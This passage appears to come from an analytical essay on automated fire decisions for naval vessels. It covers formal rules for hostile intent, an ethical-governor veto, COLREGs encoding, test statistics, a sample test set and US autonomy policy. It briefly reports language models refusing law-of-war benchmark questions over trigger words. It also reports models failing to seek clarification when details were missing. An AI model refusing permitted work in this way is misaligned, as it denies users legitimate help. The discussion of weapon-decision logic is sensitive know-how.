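The fishing boat that approached the *Rappahannock* at 28 knots in 2012 is a good test of this rule. By the Navy's account, it kept coming after warnings, so it could have met every condition except *H* if the delay were shorter than 30 seconds. Defining hostile intent as a fast, direct approach only repeats the "continues" condition, and the software would fire on the fishermen. Requiring a visible weapon would probably have spared them, but it would also fail to stop a disguised explosive boat like the one that hit the *Tutor*.

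Another option is to define *H* as a probability of attack above, say, 90%. Somebody still has to choose that threshold and the starting odds, and they have to make that judgment in an office weeks before the encounter, without seeing the boat.

Mistakes with exceptions are common. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts exceptions among a rule's conditions, as ¬*E* does here. But many rule-based programs treat anything they can't prove as false. If the bow is seven pixels wide and the camera software finds no net, such a program will conclude that there is no net. A safer program has a third value, "unknown", which leads to the default. For a distant boat seen bow-on, the answer would usually be "unknown", and the software would then hold fire.

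### Forbidden, permitted and required

The simplest programs are lists of if-then rules, like the doctrine statements in Aegis. They run fast and a lawyer can read them. Their weakness is that "fire if" can mean either that the ship may fire or that it must fire.

*Deontic logic*, which philosophers developed to reason about norms, keeps these meanings apart. If *O*(*a*) means that action *a* is required, then

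$$F(a) = O(\neg a), \qquad P(a) = \neg O(\neg a)$$

An action is forbidden (*F*) if there is a duty not to do it, and permitted (*P*) if there is no such duty. On the most natural reading, the sample order requires a warning and then permits a shot.

Writing the rules in formal logic helps to find contradictions. US rules require a captain to defend the ship, and the law of war forbids attacks on civilians. A careless translation could make firing both required and forbidden when an unidentified boat comes close. A plain if-then program might follow whichever rule it reached first, whereas a logical check can report the conflict in time for lawyers to rank the two duties.

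*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applied this approach to some of the safety rules Intel had proposed for self-driving cars. It also presented an algorithm that checks whether a system has a given obligation. A similar check could show that a weapon's rules don't require a warning before firing, but it couldn't establish whether the boat ahead is civilian.

### The ethical governor

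Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built a prototype that blocks unlawful attacks by a simulated armed aircraft. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It lets the attack go ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The certainty of the target's identification is above a threshold set for the mission.
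2. The attack breaks no prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
3. At least one active rule requires the attack.
4. Some choice of weapon and aim point keeps the expected harm to civilians within a limit that depends on the target's importance.

If a condition fails, the governor blocks the shot and reports why. The third condition is stricter than most military orders because it is met only if an order requires fire, rather than permitting it. Commanders would therefore have to rewrite the sample order to require fire.

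In one demonstration, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, it found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. It based this choice on a table that set the acceptable damage for each of five levels of military importance. Arkin and colleagues describe the table's values as purely hypothetical. In a real system, the people who filled in that table would largely be making the judgment of proportionality.

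*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the governor as a separate module with a veto. This separation is useful because engineers can inspect the governor apart from the rest of the software, but the governor still depends on what that software reports. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies the situation correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. They suggested that the aircraft could maneuver to improve a doubtful identification, but this wouldn't help when the software is confident and wrong. If the camera software labels a fishing skiff an attack boat with 98% probability, the governor won't apply the ban on attacking fishing boats.

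*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into executable clauses, which a legal officer reviews and the system checks before it acts. For some kinds of attack, several officers each have a separately run check, and the attack must pass every one. This protects against one faulty or hacked component, but not against a wrong label from a camera that feeds all the checks.

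### How "head-on" became an angle

The international collision regulations are a useful comparison, because many researchers have translated the same text into software. In a head-on encounter, both vessels should turn to starboard (right). When two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. But Jeong, Chadda and Quattrini Li (2024), in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance*, point out that the regulations don't explicitly define terms such as "head-on", so programmers have had to choose the numerical limits themselves.

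*Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) and *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) use different sets of angles. In *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (Meyers, McCord and colleagues, 2022), once the software has found that the other vessel is ahead, it chooses the rule from the difference in headings.

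| Translation of "head-on" | Direction of the other vessel | Difference in headings | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz and Okhrin | Within 5° of the bow | 175–185° | A separate score for collision risk |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Within 10° of the bow | 170–190° | Collision risk, lasting from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead |
| Meyers and colleagues | Ahead | Decides which rule applies | None for the choice of rule |

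Suppose a boat is 8° off the destroyer's starboard bow and its heading differs from the destroyer's by 189°. Waltz and Okhrin's angles make this a crossing, so the destroyer gives way and the boat should hold its course. Dietrich and colleagues' angles make it head-on, so the boat should turn. A boat that holds its course therefore breaks the rules only under Dietrich and colleagues' angles. Software that counted a breach as a sign of hostile intent would assess the same radar track differently depending on which angles it used.

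Distances also vary. Waltz and Okhrin gave a 320-metre tanker a safety zone extending one to three ship lengths from it, and they advise other designers to adjust their risk formula to the vessel. Jeong and colleagues selected encounters in which two ships would come within three nautical miles of each other in less than ten minutes. Neither choice is wrong, because a tanker needs more room than a skiff and ships have more room in open ocean than in a harbor.

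Many of these translations cover only vessels under power and leave out the special rules for boats with nets in the water. They also work poorly in crowded waters. Krasowski and Althoff (2024) note in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* that when three or more vessels meet, a ship may have to hold its course for one and turn for another, and the regulations don't resolve the conflict. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) gives each pair of vessels separate scores for avoiding collision, giving way and holding course. A destroyer among fishing boats would need a similar method just to steer lawfully.

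### Three monitors in a wave tank

Even with the same definition of "head-on", results depend on how the software predicts the other vessel's path. Dietrich and colleagues compared three monitors in a laboratory pool, using a one-metre model tugboat and a 2.6-metre model drillship. The first monitor used the vessels' current motion and the time until their closest approach. The second predicted a single path for the drillship. The third calculated all the positions the drillship might reach, and made the tugboat turn if any of them would create an encounter.

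| Monitor, head-on encounters | Detected, still water | Detected, waves | Collisions, still water | Collisions, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current motion | 100% of 12 | 90% of 10 | 0% | 10% |
| Single predicted path | 50% of 6 | 75% of 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Set of possible positions | 100% of 8 | 100% of 8 | 0% | 0% |

The samples are small, and the 38% represents three collisions. The number of head-on encounters also differed between monitors because the models never started at exactly the same angle. But the third monitor also detected every crossing, again with no collisions, so allowing for uncertainty seems to help.

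The same method would need a different trigger for a weapon. The monitor calculates a score that is positive when the rule's conditions hold, and the uncertainty gives that score a lowest value *h*<sub>min</sub> and a highest value *h*<sub>max</sub>. An unnecessary turn costs little, so the tugboat turns when the conditions might hold. A shot should require that they hold in every case the software considers possible:

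$$\text{turn if } h_{\max} > 0, \qquad \text{fire only if } h_{\min} > 0$$

A ship would turn but hold its fire at scores from −1.0 to 2.4. If its weapon used the same trigger as its collision software, the ship would also fire in that range.

### A learned policy behind a rule checker

A program can also learn to steer by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. It tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards and forms a *policy*, a way of choosing an action in each situation. The policy may work well, but nobody can read the rules from it as they could from an if-then list.

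Krasowski and Althoff add a rule checker to a learned policy. At each step, the checker identifies the maneuvers that comply with the collision rules, and the policy may choose only from those. If a collision is imminent, an emergency controller takes over. In simulations, the restricted policy always obeyed the formal rules and never collided, while unrestricted policies often broke the rules and collided, even after training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also trains a policy with formal collision rules. Under its rules, the duty to give way begins only after a new encounter has lasted for a set time, so a brief wobble in the other vessel's course doesn't trigger it.

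A rule checker for weapons could guarantee that the software never fires outside its written conditions. But the guarantee would cover only the formula, which may be a poor translation of the order. Krasowski and Althoff also assumed two motor vessels in open water and perfect knowledge of the other vessel's position and speed, which is far more than radar can provide when tracking a skiff in rough water.

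### Language models that read the orders

A language model can take the order as written, so nobody has to translate it into logic first. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, some of them fairly old, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, US rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ran from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. A few refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off their safety filters.

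A model can correctly answer a test question about how much force self-defense allows and still be unable to judge whether a particular skiff requires machine-gun fire. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) objects more broadly to standard tests because military planning rarely has one correct answer.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing real decisions by asking nine models for plans in 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Three of the nine models also scored the plans, using checklists from military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the law in 92.0% of the places where a plan could have broken it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%, and three small models in 31 to 39%. When models reasoned in writing before answering, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. Labs have since released stronger models.

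Nearly every model's plans had their lowest tactical quality in the gray-zone scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.75 in these scenarios and 0.93 in wars between states. There were only 12 gray-zone scenarios, but the pattern is consistent with the difficulty of dealing with unidentified boats.

Claude's overall score dropped more, from 0.84 to 0.52, when Li and colleagues deleted 60% of the details. It fell to 0.48 when 40% of the details had contradictory reports. The models tended to rely on whatever simple numbers remained, such as troop counts, and didn't reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If jamming and haze removed everything except a boat's range and speed, a model that did the same might treat speed as proof of an attack.

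For now, language models seem more useful before a voyage than during an encounter. A lawyer could ask one to compare the conditions in the software with the written order and list cases where they differ, then check each case without the time pressure of an approaching boat.

### Probing an opponent

Software can also act to get better evidence. Jeong and colleagues built a program that predicts whether another vessel will pass on the left or the right. When the prediction is uncertain, the program favors a course that avoids a collision and makes it clearer which side the other vessel will take. They tested it in 2,400 simulated runs and on a real boat at sea.

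*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes a more adversarial version. In October 2023, teams of two uncrewed boats tried to grab each other's flags and carry them home. One entry waited on its own side for about two minutes to see whether the opponent attacked. If the opponent stayed home, the boat crossed the middle line and paused to provoke a reaction. It classified an opponent that gave chase as "aggressive" and could then try to lure that opponent away from its flag.

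Rule-based entries averaged 8 points a game, the simple default opponent averaged 5, and entries that used reinforcement learning averaged less than 1. The rule-based average combines several entries, so it doesn't show how much the probing helped. The learned policies mostly guarded their own flags. Setup problems and strong winds also hurt them. The results cover only 22 games, which is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

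The game avoids the civilian problem because every boat is a declared player. The software has to work out how an opponent plays, and a wrong answer loses points, but it doesn't have to determine whether a boat is an opponent. At sea, a fisherman might count as "aggressive" for chasing a strange drone away from his nets, while an attacker who had studied the test could avoid that label by sitting still. Waiting two minutes for a reaction would also use a third of the six minutes that the destroyer's captain has.

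### Can software measure hostile intent?

The main objection to all these approaches is that no set of measurements can establish hostile intent, because fishermen and attackers can behave alike. The US rules contain no complete list of signs of such intent.

Captains can't see intentions either. They infer them from courses, speeds and unanswered calls, and on the *Vincennes* and the *Rappahannock* they or their crews got it wrong. The objection therefore can't rest on humans having special access to the skipper's mind.

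The objection still holds in a narrower form, because a person can use evidence that nobody listed beforehand, such as a row of floats behind the boat or a boy at the tiller. Training software on examples would help only if someone knew how to label them correctly. Jeong and colleagues could label their training data from traffic records, because the tracks show which side each vessel passed on. Nobody has comparable records for hostile intent, because confirmed attacks are few and the two sides still dispute some of the other cases.

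Defenders of the software can reply that it could block shots that break a clear rule and refer doubtful cases to a person, without needing to recognize hostile intent. Such a veto can be useful even with crude measurements. It could stop a gunner from firing before anyone has sent a warning, or at a boat that has turned away. It would sometimes block a justified shot too, so the captain would need an override. I think this reply succeeds for a ship with a crew and enough time.

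### When nobody can answer in time

Referring a case to an officer takes time. The destroyer in the earlier example has to open fire on a 40-knot boat at about 1.3 miles, so if an officer needs a minute to look and decide, the software must refer the case when the boat is still two miles out. Bow-on, the boat is then only about 15 pixels wide in the zoomed camera view. If three boats approach together and one officer takes them in turn, the officer decides on the last one after three minutes, when it is two miles closer.

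An uncrewed boat may also lose its communications link. Its software could then no longer consult a large language model in a data center, and the small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop were the least reliable. They took 27 to 31 seconds on average to reach a decision. Compressing them cut the average to 17 to 20 seconds, but legal compliance fell below 15%. This is only indirect evidence, because Li and colleagues didn't test lost communications directly.

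The designers therefore have to decide what the software does when no answer comes. If it fires, it goes from restricting people to making the decision alone, and only in the cases its designers thought too doubtful for software. If it holds fire, it still only restricts people, but an attacker can disable the defense with a jammer.

Holding fire is an easy choice when only a surveillance drone is at risk, but it is harder when an armed USV is escorting a tanker with people aboard. The USV could still move between the tanker and an approaching vessel and keep giving warnings. Commanders could also let it return fire without a communications link, because muzzle flashes and bullet strikes are much easier to measure than intent. But an explosive boat attacks without shooting, so a tanker facing that threat would still need someone nearby who can decide whether to fire.

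## Testing and approving systems that may use force

A navy that lets an escort boat return fire without a communications link needs to know how often the boat's software mistakes something harmless for gunfire. Testing can put an upper limit on that error rate, but only for conditions like those in the tests. Showing that an error is rare also takes far more trials than a navy can easily run at sea.

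### From written rules to service at sea

*Verification* checks that software does what its specification requires, and *validation* checks that the specification suits the job. A program that fires on every boat closing at more than 25 knots, as its specification requires, passes verification but fails validation, because it would have fired on the fishing boat off Dubai.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
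|---|---|---|
| Rule review by lawyers and commanders | Contradictions, missing exceptions, "must fire" where the order meant "may fire" | Whether the sensors will recognize the conditions |
| Simulation | Behavior in thousands of dangerous or rare encounters | Anything the programmers left out |
| Replay of recorded traffic | False alarms on the movements of real boats | How those boats would have reacted to a warning |
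| Hardware tests | Faults in sensors, links, weapons and cutoff switches | Behavior in real traffic |
| Trials at sea | Effects of spray, glare, rolling and other ships' equipment | Rare errors, because runs are few |
| Tests with operators | Whether people catch the software's mistakes in time | How the same people behave when they are exhausted or afraid |
| Monitoring in service | New faults and changes in traffic | Who was in most of the boats, unless someone checks |

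Reviewing the rules takes little effort because it can begin before any code exists. Lawyers can apply a draft rule to past encounters by hand, and if it would have led the system to fire on the trader at Suez, they can change it the same day.

Hardware tests and sea trials are most useful when testers cause failures on purpose. For example, they could disconnect a ship's identification equipment to see whether the crew notices, since the *Gettysburg*'s crew did not. Some trials also need at least two ships to catch problems like the one on the *Jarrett*.

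In tests with operators, testers can plant wrong labels and count how many the crew catches. They should also count how many correct labels the crew overturns, because the earlier calculation of how much a human check helps depends on both rates. Crews in a drill expect something to happen, so long, dull sessions with few planted errors would give more realistic figures than an hour of constant alarms.

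In September 2026, the US Navy opened a center in Virginia that will test uncrewed craft under realistic conditions, including with weak or missing communications (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, wrote that systems that don't work "will be improved, redirected, or stopped" and that the measure of success is how much combat power the Navy can repeatedly generate. A useful second measure would be how many harmless boats each system misjudges.

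### How many error-free trials are enough

Suppose a system has a true error rate *q*, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5% and solve for *q*:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

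The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, an error-free record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Error-free trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 43 | About 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The top row shows the number of harmless fishing encounters in Reifschneider's study. None of them set off the motion checks, but the true false-alarm rate could still be near 7%.

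If a fleet's weapons had to judge 200 harmless boats a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean a wrongful shot about every 50 days. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 trials without an error, or just over four years at 20 staged encounters a day. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A simulator could run them all overnight, but the resulting bound on the error rate would apply only to simulated boats.

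Testers need separate trials to measure missed threats, because software that handles fishing boats well may still fail to detect attacks. Even if it detects all of 60 staged attacks, it could still miss up to 5% of similar attacks.

### Why one day at sea is not a thousand trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial gives fresh information. Encounters on the same day share the same weather, glare, sensor faults and local fishing habits, so if the software copes with one boat it will probably cope with the next. A standard correction for *m* encounters per day is

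$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *n*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent trials that would be about as informative, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same day. The table applies it to 30,000 error-free encounters, recorded at 1,000 a day for 30 days.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
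| 0.01 | 2,730 | 1 in 910 |
| 0.05 | 589 | 1 in 196 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 in 10 |

Even a weak correlation between test results removes most of their value as evidence, so adding days, places and kinds of weather helps more than adding boats on the same day. Testers don't know the correlation, ρ, in advance, and they can't estimate it from a record with no errors.

A system's overall error rate can change when it moves to another port, even if its software hasn't changed. Suppose it misjudges 2% of boats working nets and 0.01% of all other harmless boats. Its overall error rate for harmless boats is about 3 in 10,000 if boats working nets make up 1% of those it encounters, but about 81 in 10,000 if they make up 40%, as they might at the height of a fishing season. Testers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate error rate for each kind of boat, so that commanders can recalculate the overall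 rate for the waters they are entering.

A change of tactics is harder to correct for, because attackers choose their behavior after seeing what the defense does. A system's clean record against fast boats is almost no evidence of how it would handle a slow boat disguised with dummies.

Software updates cause a similar problem. When engineers retrain the camera software, the earlier trial results apply to a version no longer in use. A navy that updates its software every month will therefore never have four years of trials on one version. Engineers can rerun recorded encounters to look for new errors, but repeating the sea trials costs more.

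Navies can collect more evidence by running the software in *shadow mode* aboard ordinary warships. It receives live sensor data and records when it would have fired, but it is not connected to a weapon. If a fleet encountered 200 harmless boats a day, the software would record 30,000 encounters in 150 days, across many places and kinds of weather. However, few of the boats would be attackers, and the crew would have to confirm who was in each boat before anyone could score the software's decision.

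### A test set for ambiguous boats

The six cases below are a sample design for testing a crew and its software together. Real boat handlers play the harmless roles, and a remote-controlled boat with dummies aboard plays the attacker. The weapons stay disconnected, and neither the crew nor the software receives advance information about which case is coming.

| Boat | What it does | Correct response | Loses points for | Fails the run for |
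|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman tending nets | Speeds towards the ship to turn it away, ignores the radio | Warn with light and horn, turn away from the nets | Treating silence as strong evidence | Any shot |
| Boat with a failed engine | Drifts towards the ship, fires a flare | Keep clear, report possible distress, offer help | Labeling the flare hostile | Any shot |
| Curious youths | Race in, film the ship, turn away at the horn | Warn early, lower the alert when they turn | Noticing the turn late | Any shot |
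| Smuggler | No AIS, runs for the coast | Track the boat and tell a patrol | Losing track of the boat | Any shot |
| Spotter | Keeps pace at four miles, makes regular radio calls | Record the evidence and refer it to a commander | Reporting a guess as a fact | Any attack that a commander hasn't ordered |
| Attacker | Fishes normally, turns in at two miles, follows the ship's turns | Warn if time allows, alert an officer, fire once the orders permit it | Skipping a warning there was time to give | Reaching one mile unopposed |

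A system that fires on a harmless boat during testing must fail the whole test. If testers averaged that result with the other scores, good results against attackers could hide an error that could kill civilians. Testers should run the spotter case twice, once under peacetime orders and once under wartime orders, because the permitted response differs.

The fisherman and the attacker should also behave identically until the boat is two miles away. Until then nobody can tell them apart, so the scoring should reward software for reporting its uncertainty, as the *Brier score* does. If the software gives a probability *p* of attack, its penalty is (*p* − 1)² when the boat is an attacker and *p*² when it isn't. An answer of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25. An answer of 2% receives almost no penalty for each fisherman but 0.96 for each attacker, which averages 0.48 when there are equal numbers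 of each.

Testers would repeat each case in three kinds of light and three sea states, with AIS accurate or false and the communications link working or jammed. Running each of the 216 combinations ten times gives 2,160 runs. If the system never fires in the 1,800 runs where the boat isn't attacking, testers could at best conclude that its rate of wrongful shots is below one in 600. For the fisherman alone, with 360 runs, the limit is one in 120. The test set can therefore expose a bad system but is much too small to prove that a system is safe.

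DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a program called ASIMOV in 2024 to develop benchmarks that would measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Grading difficulty separately would be useful here, because software could get a high average score from easy cases in open water and still fail among fishing nets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

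The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers three kinds of system.

| Kind of weapon system | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A missile homing in on a boat that an officer chose |
| Autonomous | Can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated | A gun that fires on any boat meeting a doctrine statement |
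| Operator-supervised autonomous | As above, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | The same gun with a sailor ready to order hold fire |

A *specific target group* can be a particular flotilla but not a general class of vessel. An operator who selects three boats on a screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a rule covering all small, fast boats makes the weapon autonomous.

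The boundary is less clear once the targets move. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes drones sent to attack a tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. It's uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A Corsair sent after a minelayer 34 minutes away would raise the same question if its software had to distinguish the minelayer from other boats.

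The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research organization CSIS, discusses the 2012 version and says the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text doesn't contain it either. Tan notes that the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had left the wording vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Vague wording is reasonable for a policy covering both missile defense and small boats, but it gives testers nothing to measure.

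Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the weapon stops or asks an operator if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review, which sensibly addresses the problem of the changed port.

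### The exemptions that matter at sea

Several uses don't need the senior review. These include using an operator-supervised weapon to defend a crewed ship against urgent or massed attacks, or to defend a deployed uncrewed vessel, provided that the weapon engages materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

The word "materiel" fits a missile or an explosive boat with nobody aboard, but the directive doesn't explain how the word applies to a skiff with three men in it. If the exemption doesn't cover boats with people aboard, a weapon's need for review depends on whether anyone is aboard the target, which crews and camera footage have often failed to establish.

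The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is also worded more broadly than the one for crewed ships, because it doesn't mention urgent or massed attacks. A weapon guarding an empty Saildrone could therefore escape senior review when one guarding a destroyer might not. That seems backwards, because an empty boat is worth so little compared with a fisherman's life. But the exemption requires an operator who can intervene, so it would be hard to claim for a weapon designed to keep firing after it loses contact with its operator.

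Weapons exempt from the senior review still have to go through legal review and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. An enacted law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

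The directive calls for fewer *unintended engagements*, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An officer who approves a shot at a fishing boat because he believes it is an attacker does intend to hit that boat. On a narrow reading of the definition, testers might therefore not count the shot as an unintended engagement, even though it is the worst kind of identification error.

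### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Tan described the review as still under way in late July. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public one. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or made changes without publishing them.

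*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a single manager for the Pentagon's uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the services' scattered drone programs. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but the memo says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

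These changes leave open how to treat software that chooses targets for weapons it doesn't control. If a program ranks suspicious boats and an officer approves the top one each time, the missile counts as semi-autonomous, even though the software did most of the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat such a targeting process as a weapon system in its own right and change its doctrine, tactics and training to match. This makes sense for small boats, because mislabeling one can kill a fisherman whichever system fires the missile.

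### What governments have promised about human control

A 2024 British defense policy requires "appropriate human oversight," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Related British doctrine describes the aim as meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to a UN expert group. Like the American policy, the British one lets the amount of human involvement depend on the situation, although its wording sounds stricter. Either policy could allow a gun that fires automatically at missiles, and neither phrase specifies how long an officer must have to look at a skiff.

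In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. The word "involve" could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that an officer loaded a doctrine statement the day before.

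### Faster fielding or more proof

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. A defense that spends four years in trials protects nobody during that time, and the Houthis or the Guard may have changed their boats by then. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that competitors are already using autonomous technology. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force similarly said the task force would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat.

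The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, and it gave agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. The disagreement is therefore more about who decides whether the tests are sufficient and who can see the results than about whether to test.

A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rushed update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

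Outsiders have little evidence for judging these concerns. The Pentagon has mostly not disclosed which weapons the directive's review process covers, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). When the current version of the directive came out, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews, few waivers, and a treaty restricting such weapons. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office can evaluate the systems it oversees, but it doesn't oversee all of them. Independent testers would have less reason than a program's own managers to stop looking for problems once the results were good.

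Published inquiries into civilian harm would help with a different problem, which is that wrongful shots can go unrecognized. Suppose only a share *s* of them ever comes to light. After *n* shots with no confirmed mistake, the upper bound on the share that were wrongful is not 3/*n* but

$$q \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

With 300 shots, the bound is 1% if every wrongful shot is reported, but 5% if only one in five is. A navy that doesn't look for survivors, compare radio logs or answer the other side's claims therefore can't rely on its clean record. The directive requires monitoring after fielding, but it doesn't mention inquiries into civilian harm.

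Opponents of publication can fairly object that an inquiry may reveal how far a camera can see or what behavior leads a ship to fire, but a navy can withhold those details and still publish who was in the boat, what warnings they could have heard and which part of the system was wrong. The Pentagon did roughly this in its report on the *Vincennes*, which left out the doctrine settings but disclosed the crew's mistake about altitude.

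Software that only detects boats and sounds a horn can go to sea soon, since its mistakes do little harm and crews can correct them. Meanwhile, the firing rule could run in shadow mode on the same ships. Commanders would connect it to a weapon only after independent testers had compared its recorded decisions with what the crews later learned about the boats.
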